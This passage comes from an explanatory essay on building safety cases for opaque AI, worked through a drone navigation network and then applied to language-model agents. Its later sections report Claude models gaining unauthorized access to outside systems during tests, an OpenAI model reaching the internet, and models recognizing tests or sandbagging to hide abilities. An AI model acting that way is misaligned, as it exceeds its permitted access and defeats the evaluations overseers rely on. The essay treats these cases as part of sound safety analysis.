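A simple limit would avoid relying on them. During the outage, the drone could also run the strapdown equations without the network and keep the final estimate $\hat p$ close to that result, $p_{\text{phys}}$. Suppose 1.3 m of the remaining margin covers noise, which makes the bound for the physics-based estimate 13 m. If the network may move the estimate by at most 2 m, then for the true position $p$

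$$\lVert \hat p - p \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \hat p - p_{\text{phys}} \rVert + \lVert p_{\text{phys}} - p \rVert \;\le\; 2 + 13 = 15 \text{ m}$$

This holds for any network weights if the 13 m bound is correct. But the limit is useful only when integration alone is accurate enough. After 60 seconds, the errors in the table would add up to about 118 m, and a network confined to within 2 m of the physics-based result could reduce that by at most 2 m.

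In the third design, the drone adds up the network's velocity estimates and takes its heading from the gyroscopes. It travels 100 m during the outage, so a heading error of one degree adds 1.7 m to the position error. After this and the initial 2 m error, the network can contribute up to 11.3 m, which corresponds to an average velocity error of 0.56 m/s.

Published results fall on both sides of this limit. Networks trained with true velocities had errors of about 0.35 m/s on two of the drone datasets that Qiu and colleagues used. Kuruppu Arachchige and Kämäräinen's improved network had errors between 0.46 and 4.8 m/s on the held-out flights they tested. These figures are not quite comparable with the limit, because some velocity errors cancel over 20 seconds.

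| Design | Claims needed | Available evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | Errors at the start of the outage stay within the table's limits | Drift formulas, sensor measurements, test flights | Bad satellite fixes before the outage; unmodelled vibration |
| Network feeding the filter | The network's errors and covariance meet the filter's assumptions, or a limit confines its influence | The filter's evidence, plus comparisons of the network's errors with its covariance | Correlated errors and unfamiliar flights; the limit stops helping in long outages |
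| Network alone | Average velocity error stays below 0.56 m/s in every outage | Test flights | No bound for flights unlike the tests |

### What test flights can establish

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

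$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Supporting a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour therefore takes about 30 million flight hours without a failure. Flying continuously, one drone would need about 3,400 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would need about 3.4 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 47 million hours. Retraining the network would restart the count, unless the developers could show that the old results still applied.

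Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing alone can't show that safety-critical software meets a very low failure rate, as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. The argument applies to conventional programs too, and is partly why aviation relies on a process like DO-178C, which calls for evidence about requirements and code instead of a measured failure rate. That evidence is weaker for a neural network, and testing alone can't make up for this when the acceptable failure rate is very low.

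Testing can support a more modest requirement. If one failure in 1,000 outages is acceptable, perhaps because the drone is light and flies over a fenced site, about 3,000 independent outages without a failure are enough. At 20 seconds each, they total only 17 hours.

The developers can create many of these outages from ordinary flight recordings by withholding the satellite readings from the estimator for 20 seconds, then using those readings to measure its error. A hundred hours of recordings contain 18,000 such stretches. If all were independent and none contained a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 6,000 outages. But stretches from the same day share the same wind, payload and sensor temperature. If each day counts as one independent trial, 50 days of flying without a failure give an upper bound of 6%.

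These replayed outages are also flawed because the autopilot was using satellite positions to hold the drone at 5 m/s during the recordings. A network could learn that this drone flies at 5 m/s and show only a small error in the replay. In a real outage, the autopilot relies on the network's estimate. If a gust slows the drone to 4 m/s and the network still reports 5 m/s, the autopilot does not correct the speed, and the estimated position is wrong by 20 m after 20 seconds. Some tests therefore have to withhold the satellite signal from the autopilot in flight while a separate receiver records the true path.

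### What formal verification can prove about a network

Formal verification can prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a set, including inputs nobody has tested. A common property is local robustness. For a window of readings $z$, a network $f$ and every altered window $z'$,

$$\lVert z' - z \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lVert f(z') - f(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

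In words, if no reading changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the output changes by at most $\delta$.

One way to prove this is to pass ranges of numbers through the network instead of single readings. Suppose $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit in the network calculates $2x_1 - x_2$, which must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. Another outputs $x_1$, and the next layer subtracts twice this from the first unit's output. Combining the two ranges gives a result between −1.0 and 0. The true result is $-x_2$, which lies between −0.6 and −0.4. The calculated range contains the true one but is five times as wide, because the method ignores the fact that both units depend on $x_1$.

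Such errors can accumulate over many layers until the bound is useless. More exact methods track the dependence but need far more computation. Paterson and colleagues say that robustness proofs do not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry.

Engineers can make the problem smaller by proving robustness to one particular physical change. Paterson and colleagues describe a tool, DeepCert, that can verify that an image classification stays the same for any fog level below some limit. For the drone, a similar proof might cover every constant accelerometer bias up to 0.05 m/s². Such a proof would be useful evidence because a bias is a known fault with a measurable size.

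Proving that a network is robust does not prove that it is accurate. Suppose the drone flies at 5 m/s, the network estimates 4 m/s, and a proof shows that small sensor errors change the estimate by at most 0.05 m/s. The estimate will stay between 3.95 and 4.05 m/s, and after a 20-second outage the estimated position will be off by about 20 m.

To prove accuracy, engineers would need a specification that gives the correct displacement for every window of readings. No such specification exists, because the readings don't determine the velocity. Even the rotor signals can be the same for a drone hovering in still air and one drifting freely with a steady 2 m/s wind, so a network's velocity must be wrong by at least 1 m/s for one of them, which adds up to at least 20 m over 20 seconds. The safety case for a network alone therefore needs a claim about the wind or how the drone flies, and improving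 the network can't remove that need. A filter that carries forward the velocity from before the outage doesn't have this problem.

Networks that approximate a known function are easier to verify. Clavière, an engineer at the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, describes a method that divides the input space into smaller and smaller regions and bounds the network's error in each. The method suits networks with few inputs, each within known limits. A one-second window from a 200 Hz IMU contains 1,200 numbers. Splitting each number's range in two would give about 10³⁶¹ regions, and the engineers would still have no correct answer to compare the output with.

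A learned component can be verified against partial specifications, such as a maximum speed or the symmetry rules behind EqNIO and GINIO, but it can meet them and still estimate the wrong speed.

### When the filter's assumptions are false

So far the physics-based filter seems to have the better safety case, but its proof may rest on assumptions that real systems don't meet. Small calibration errors made some of Ćaran and colleagues' simulated runs diverge, and most of the horizontal errors on Hu and colleagues' main drive were far larger than the reported covariance implied. Someone could reasonably trust a network with thousands of good test flights more than a proof that assumes the wrong noise model for the sensor.

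Let $A$ mean that the filter's assumptions hold during an outage. The probability of failure is then

$$P(\text{fail}) = P(A)\,P(\text{fail}\mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(\text{fail}\mid \text{not } A)$$

Suppose a proof shows that the filter fails once in a billion outages if $A$ holds. If $A$ is false in one outage in 1,000, and the filter then fails one time in ten, the total is about one failure in 10,000 outages, almost all of them when $A$ is false. A network with no failures in 30,000 independent, representative outages would have an upper bound of about the same size on its failure rate.

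The objection is correct about the theorem, but it doesn't settle which design to choose. The developers can run the filter through the same 30,000 outages, so the tests are a reason to choose the network only if it does better in them. They can also check the filter's assumptions one at a time. For example, they can easily measure every drone's accelerometer bias before take-off, which addresses one way the proof could fail.

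Relying on the network's test results also means assuming that future outages will resemble the tests. This assumption is harder to check because nobody has a full list of the features that matter to the network. For instance, IMO's designers might not have guessed that a racetrack's compass direction would matter to their network.

For a 20-second outage, the filter's case is therefore stronger, provided that the developers test its assumptions about the start of the outage. For a 60-second outage, the filter's proof may still be correct, but it allows an error of 118 m, far above the drone's 15 m limit. A network would have to keep its average velocity error below about 0.13 m/s to meet that limit, and the drone results above do not support such a strict bound. If a future network achieved this in enough varied flights, and the required failure rate were not very strict, it could deserve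 more confidence than the filter. If the acceptable rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, neither design would have an adequate case, and the drone would need another sensor or a different route.

### Updating confidence in operation

A safety case written before the first delivery can become outdated as propellers wear or the drone enters service in a windier city. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. A team had applied AMLAS to it, but deployment revealed hazards that the designers had not identified. The team had to reconsider the original hazard analysis, because automatically updating a failure rate would not have been enough.

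Recent research also tries to update the confidence in individual claims automatically. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, represent confidence with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After $r$ successful observations and $s$ failures, these are

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

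Their example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then raised the uncertainty because they were not sure how good the test data was.

In operation, a safety performance indicator checks ten camera frames at a time. A frame fails if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17, which the method combines with the existing confidence in the network. If any frames fail, the method also moves some of the belief to disbelief. Confidence therefore drops at once after a failure and recovers slowly.

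Herd and Heinemann chose this rule so that operators would respond quickly, and they acknowledge that it departs from standard Bayesian statistics. The resulting belief is best used as a warning signal, because it is not an estimate of the failure rate. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, which is doubtful when the groups show the same roadworks. They tested the method only in simulation, where the true position of every cone was known.

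The drone could get a similar reference from its satellite receiver. Every 20 seconds in good reception, it could compare the network's estimate of its movement with the satellite measurement and count a difference of more than 11 m as a failure. After $n$ comparisons without a failure, the statistical model behind the three formulas gives an expected failure probability of $1/(n+2)$. That is about 1% after 100 comparisons, and reaching 10⁻⁷ would take about ten million. Operational flights would need as many comparisons as test flights, although a large fleet would collect them faster.

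These comparisons stop during an outage, when the drone most needs them. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose a method that does not need the correct answer at runtime. They analyze hazards and their causes to build a Bayesian network, a model that links events through conditional probabilities, for a self-parking car. The car measures conditions such as fog, light and its own speed, and the network uses them to calculate how well the object detector is likely to perform and how uncertain that estimate is.

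A drone could do the same with vibration, temperature and the wind it measured before losing the signal. Its calculated confidence would fall if it lost the signal in stronger wind than its developers had tested. But the model can respond only to conditions that the developers included and the drone can measure. If the developers forgot that a swinging parcel affects the network, confidence would stay high while the parcel swung.

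The drone also has to respond to low confidence before it loses the signal, while it can still take a route with better reception or wait for the wind to drop. After that, even hovering depends on the velocity estimate that is in doubt.

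## What carries over to safety cases for other opaque AI systems?

The developers of the delivery drone have advantages that most builders of opaque AI systems lack. They can measure the drone's true position and express the estimator's errors in metres. The network has one narrow task, and the equations of motion provide a check that doesn't depend on its weights. Its training doesn't reward it for behaving differently during a test.

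Networks that interpret medical images or a car's surroundings share some of these advantages, but language-model agents, which carry out open-ended tasks by writing text and code and operating software, share very few.

| Feature | Inertial navigation | Medical imaging | Driving perception | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer available | Yes, from a second tracking system | For some patients, often late | Mostly, from laser scans and human labels | Only for tasks with a checkable result |
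| Errors have a unit | Metres | No common unit for missed and false diagnoses | Metres for position, none for a missed object | No |
| Narrow task | Yes | Yes | Narrow output, open surroundings | No |
| Independent check | Equations of motion | Other medical tests | Geometry, radar, later images | Mainly limits on what the agent can reach |
| No incentive to mislead monitors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

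### Finding and measuring errors

Suppose a network reads 10,000 screening scans and flags 300. Doctors biopsy those 300 patients and find 60 cancers, so the hospital soon knows that 240 alarms were false. Nobody biopsies the other 9,700 patients, and a missed cancer may not be discovered for years. The network detected 75% of all the cancers if it missed 20, but only 50% if it missed 60, and the hospital's records would look the same at first in both cases.

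Missed cancers and false alarms also have no common unit, so someone has to decide how many unnecessary biopsies one earlier diagnosis is worth. Driving has a similar problem. A detected pedestrian's estimated position can be wrong by two metres, but a pedestrian the network misses has no estimated position, so there is no error to measure. Herd and Heinemann's network missed 106 of 2,440 traffic cones, but that count does not separate cones on the verge from cones in the car's path.

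Developers of self-driving cars can at least check a network's earlier output against later data, because the car gets closer to the objects ahead. If the network first detects a cone at 30 m, they can go back through the recording and check whether it should have detected the cone at 60 m.

Some of a language model's work can be checked directly, for example by running a program's tests or using software to check a formal proof. Harmful behaviour is harder to count. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481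 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that the search missed few unknown ones. A search that overlooks half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16, and the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 53%. That bound holds only if the four are typical, and they may not be, because they all came from tests built by the same outside company. Using Claude as the reviewer also introduces a shared source of error, much as a second IMU does when it feeds the same network as the first. If Claude tends not to recognize some kind of behaviour as harmful, it could both behave that way and overlook it in the transcripts.

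People can also disagree about what an incident means. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress attributing such incidents to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Investigators can measure how far a drone strayed before they agree on why, but the seriousness of the AI incidents depends partly on their cause.

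### Open-ended tasks and outside checks

The drone's developers know what output they want before they start training. Lee and colleagues give three reasons why this approach fails for general-purpose AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Evaluators often lack a stable correct answer, so they argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Those people or that software may never have been certified either. And a company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control when that model changes.

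Comparing a system with people can support only a limited claim. If two officials agree on 80% of the bids they assess, a system that agrees with each of them 80% of the time could be better or worse than both. An unannounced update to the system weakens the safety case more than this limitation does, because it is like retraining the drone's network without telling the people who tested it.

Physical checks are also possible in medicine and driving. A blood test can check an image network's diagnosis because it does not share the network's faults, and a pedestrian tracker is wrong if it shows someone moving ten metres between two images taken a tenth of a second apart. An AI system's research plan can't be checked this way, because there is no equation of motion for a good plan.

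A limit that holds regardless of a model's weights carries over best from the inertial work. For example, the drone's developers could keep a learned estimate within 2 m of the physics-based one. Similarly, an AI developer can run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. If the sandbox has no route to the internet, the model can't send output to an outside computer over the internet, however badly it behaves.

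As with a filter, the guarantee depends on the real system matching its description. In the four Claude incidents, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. OpenAI had a similar failure in September 2026, when a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

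Engineers can test these claims without understanding the model. But someone still has to notice a problem before giving the halt order, and an agent that issues ten commands a second could issue another 350 before it stops. Confinement also prevents useful actions, just as the 2 m limit prevents the drone's network from correcting a large drift. An agent without internet access can't do most of the jobs people want agents to do.

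### Tests that a model can recognize

Statistical arguments from testing assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. An inertial network can violate this assumption when conditions differ, but not in order to influence the test result. A language model can sometimes detect from the wording or setting that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). It could then behave better than usual, or deliberately perform poorly to hide an ability (sandbagging).

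Suppose a model behaves safely whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes a share $q$ of $n$ tests. Only the other tests provide evidence about its behaviour in use. If none of them shows a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about

$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{(1-q)\,n}$$

If the model recognizes none of the 3,000 tests ($q = 0$), the bound is one failure in 1,000 uses. If it recognizes 90% of them, the bound is one in 100. If it might recognize all of them, the tests give no bound, and more tests of the same kind do not help. Evaluators also have to estimate $q$ from a model that may have a reason to hide it.

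A system's outputs can mislead even without a motive to deceive. The AI-IMU network's covariances were unrealistic because its designers had trained it only to reduce position error. Similarly, if people prefer confident answers, a language model trained on their approval could learn to express more confidence than its accuracy justifies. Developers therefore have to compare a model's stated confidence with its real errors before using it as evidence, as they would with a network's covariance.

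### How developers argue that general-purpose models are safe

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for the most capable AI models as nascent. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI treats as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By November, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

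Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives a detailed example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developers did not intend, makes eight main claims. The first two are that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The next two are that severe unknown misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all contexts is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. Two more are that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if either kind of unknown misalignment did occur, though Anthropic calls this only "somewhat likely" for the pervasive kind. The last two are that Anthropic has considered enough threats and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

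Anthropic supports the claim about unknown, pervasive misalignment with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the training of the current models and an assessment of their behaviour. Suppose each argument would wrongly clear a misaligned model one time in five. All four would do so together only once in 625 cases if their errors were independent, but one time in five if the same blind spot caused every error. Full independence is implausible because the arguments about earlier models and current behaviour both depend on Anthropic being able to detect misalignment. TLIO's overlapping windows also had correlated errors, but the navigation team could measure the correlation.

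METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess is that the risk was indeed low, but they base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

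Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Arguing that an AI system is safe because its capabilities are limited is like arguing that a drone is too light to injure anyone. It can be a good argument, and nobody needs to understand the navigation network to make it. But it no longer holds when someone builds a heavier drone, and AI developers are trying to make their models more capable.

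The tests behind the argument are also becoming too easy. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before. METR could not use these tasks to put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reported that Anthropic's own best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the research abilities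 of public models were also becoming harder to measure.

METR's reviews of a separate risk, that AI could automate research and development, show how quickly the margin can shrink. In May, METR (2026) agreed, based on other evidence including its own tests, that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and it counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

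### Is the sacrifice necessary?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that accuracy requires giving up understanding. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use, at predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years.

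Rudin also gives a general reason to expect this. If many different models fit the data almost equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is interpretable. RoNIN's results meet that condition, since three quite different network architectures had almost the same error for new people. But all three are opaque, and the step counter, which is easy to understand, had an error about five times as large. Nobody has shown that an interpretable estimator can come close to the networks' accuracy when people carry their phones however they like. That doesn't prove that none exists, since researchers have put far more effort into the networks.

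Her argument is stronger when engineers can write down the useful knowledge. On AI-IMU's highway recording, a filter with two explicit assumptions about how cars move achieved most of the improvement, and the network added the rest. On the MIPO robot, an invariant filter with leg sensors came within a factor of two of the best network. A developer should therefore try the explicit assumption or the extra sensor first, and use that as the baseline for the network instead of double integration.

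However, interpretability alone does not make a system safe. An engineer could read every equation in Ćaran and colleagues' robot filter, but it still diverged in some runs because its calibration was slightly wrong. Engineers can find such a fault more easily in a readable model, but only if they look for it.

### Is proven accuracy enough?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that lithium's effect on mood is still not well understood. Plausible theories of disease have also led to treatments that did not work. He concludes that careful evidence of accuracy can matter more than an explanation, provided hospitals use a system only for the task it was validated for.

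For a phone that guides someone through a shopping centre, the evidence from inertial navigation supports London's view. The networks are far more accurate than double integration, testers can measure this, and an error of a few metres does little harm. But London's condition is harder to meet than it sounds. A drug label can exclude children or people with kidney disease because a doctor can recognize them. IMO, the drone-racing system, was validated only for a racetrack with a particular compass direction, and nobody would have thought to list that as a limit.

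Accuracy on past records can also mislead when the system will change what happens next. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model trained on hospital records that had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. This was true in the records because hospitals gave asthma patients more intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to send those patients home, it would have removed the care that made the prediction true. The drone's replayed outages have the same flaw, since the autopilot was using satellite positions when the developers made the recordings.

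The comparison with drugs also works only for moderate risks. If no patient in a trial of 3,000 has a particular serious side effect, the upper bound on its rate is about one in 1,000, which may be acceptable for people who are already ill. Aviation's limits are thousands of times stricter, and no trial of that size could show that an opaque system meets them.

### Guarantees against a world model

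In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that AI developers should provide quantitative safety guarantees instead of relying on tests alone. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm. They describe levels of ambition for each part, so developers don't need to start with a complete model of the world.

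Inertial navigation already has something close to a world model, a specification and a proof that the specification is met. For the drone's 20-second outage, the world model is the strapdown equations and the limits on the starting errors, the specification is a position error below 15 m, and the proof comes from the drift formulas. Protection levels for satellite navigation go further by attaching a probability to the error bound.

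For a 60-second outage, however, the bound is far too loose, so the guarantee stops being useful at about the outage length where the network becomes valuable. A tight bound for a phone in a pocket would need a world model that includes how people walk, and nobody has one.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes a broader version of this objection. It argues that a proof covers only a model of the physical world, that many of the most worrying threats are too complex to model, and that we often cannot measure the starting conditions precisely enough. The drone example supports the last point even for a simple system, since an extra 0.2 m/s of velocity error at the start of the outage breaks the guarantee.

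Developers can write precise specifications for parts of a language-model agent's job, such as requiring that no data leave a sandbox or that a program sort every list correctly. But "Do not deceive the user" has no agreed mathematical form, and a world model for it would have to include what the user believes. This doesn't refute the framework, since a proof about the sandbox would still be worth having, but an agent with broad access would need other evidence for most of what it does.

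Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help build the world models and proofs. Software can check a finished proof even if the system that wrote it is opaque, so this part of the plan requires little trust in that system. Reviewers would have to judge for themselves whether the world model matches the world, because software cannot check this in the same way. They could easily miss a 1% error in a wheel's radius, even in a model of a four-wheeled robot.
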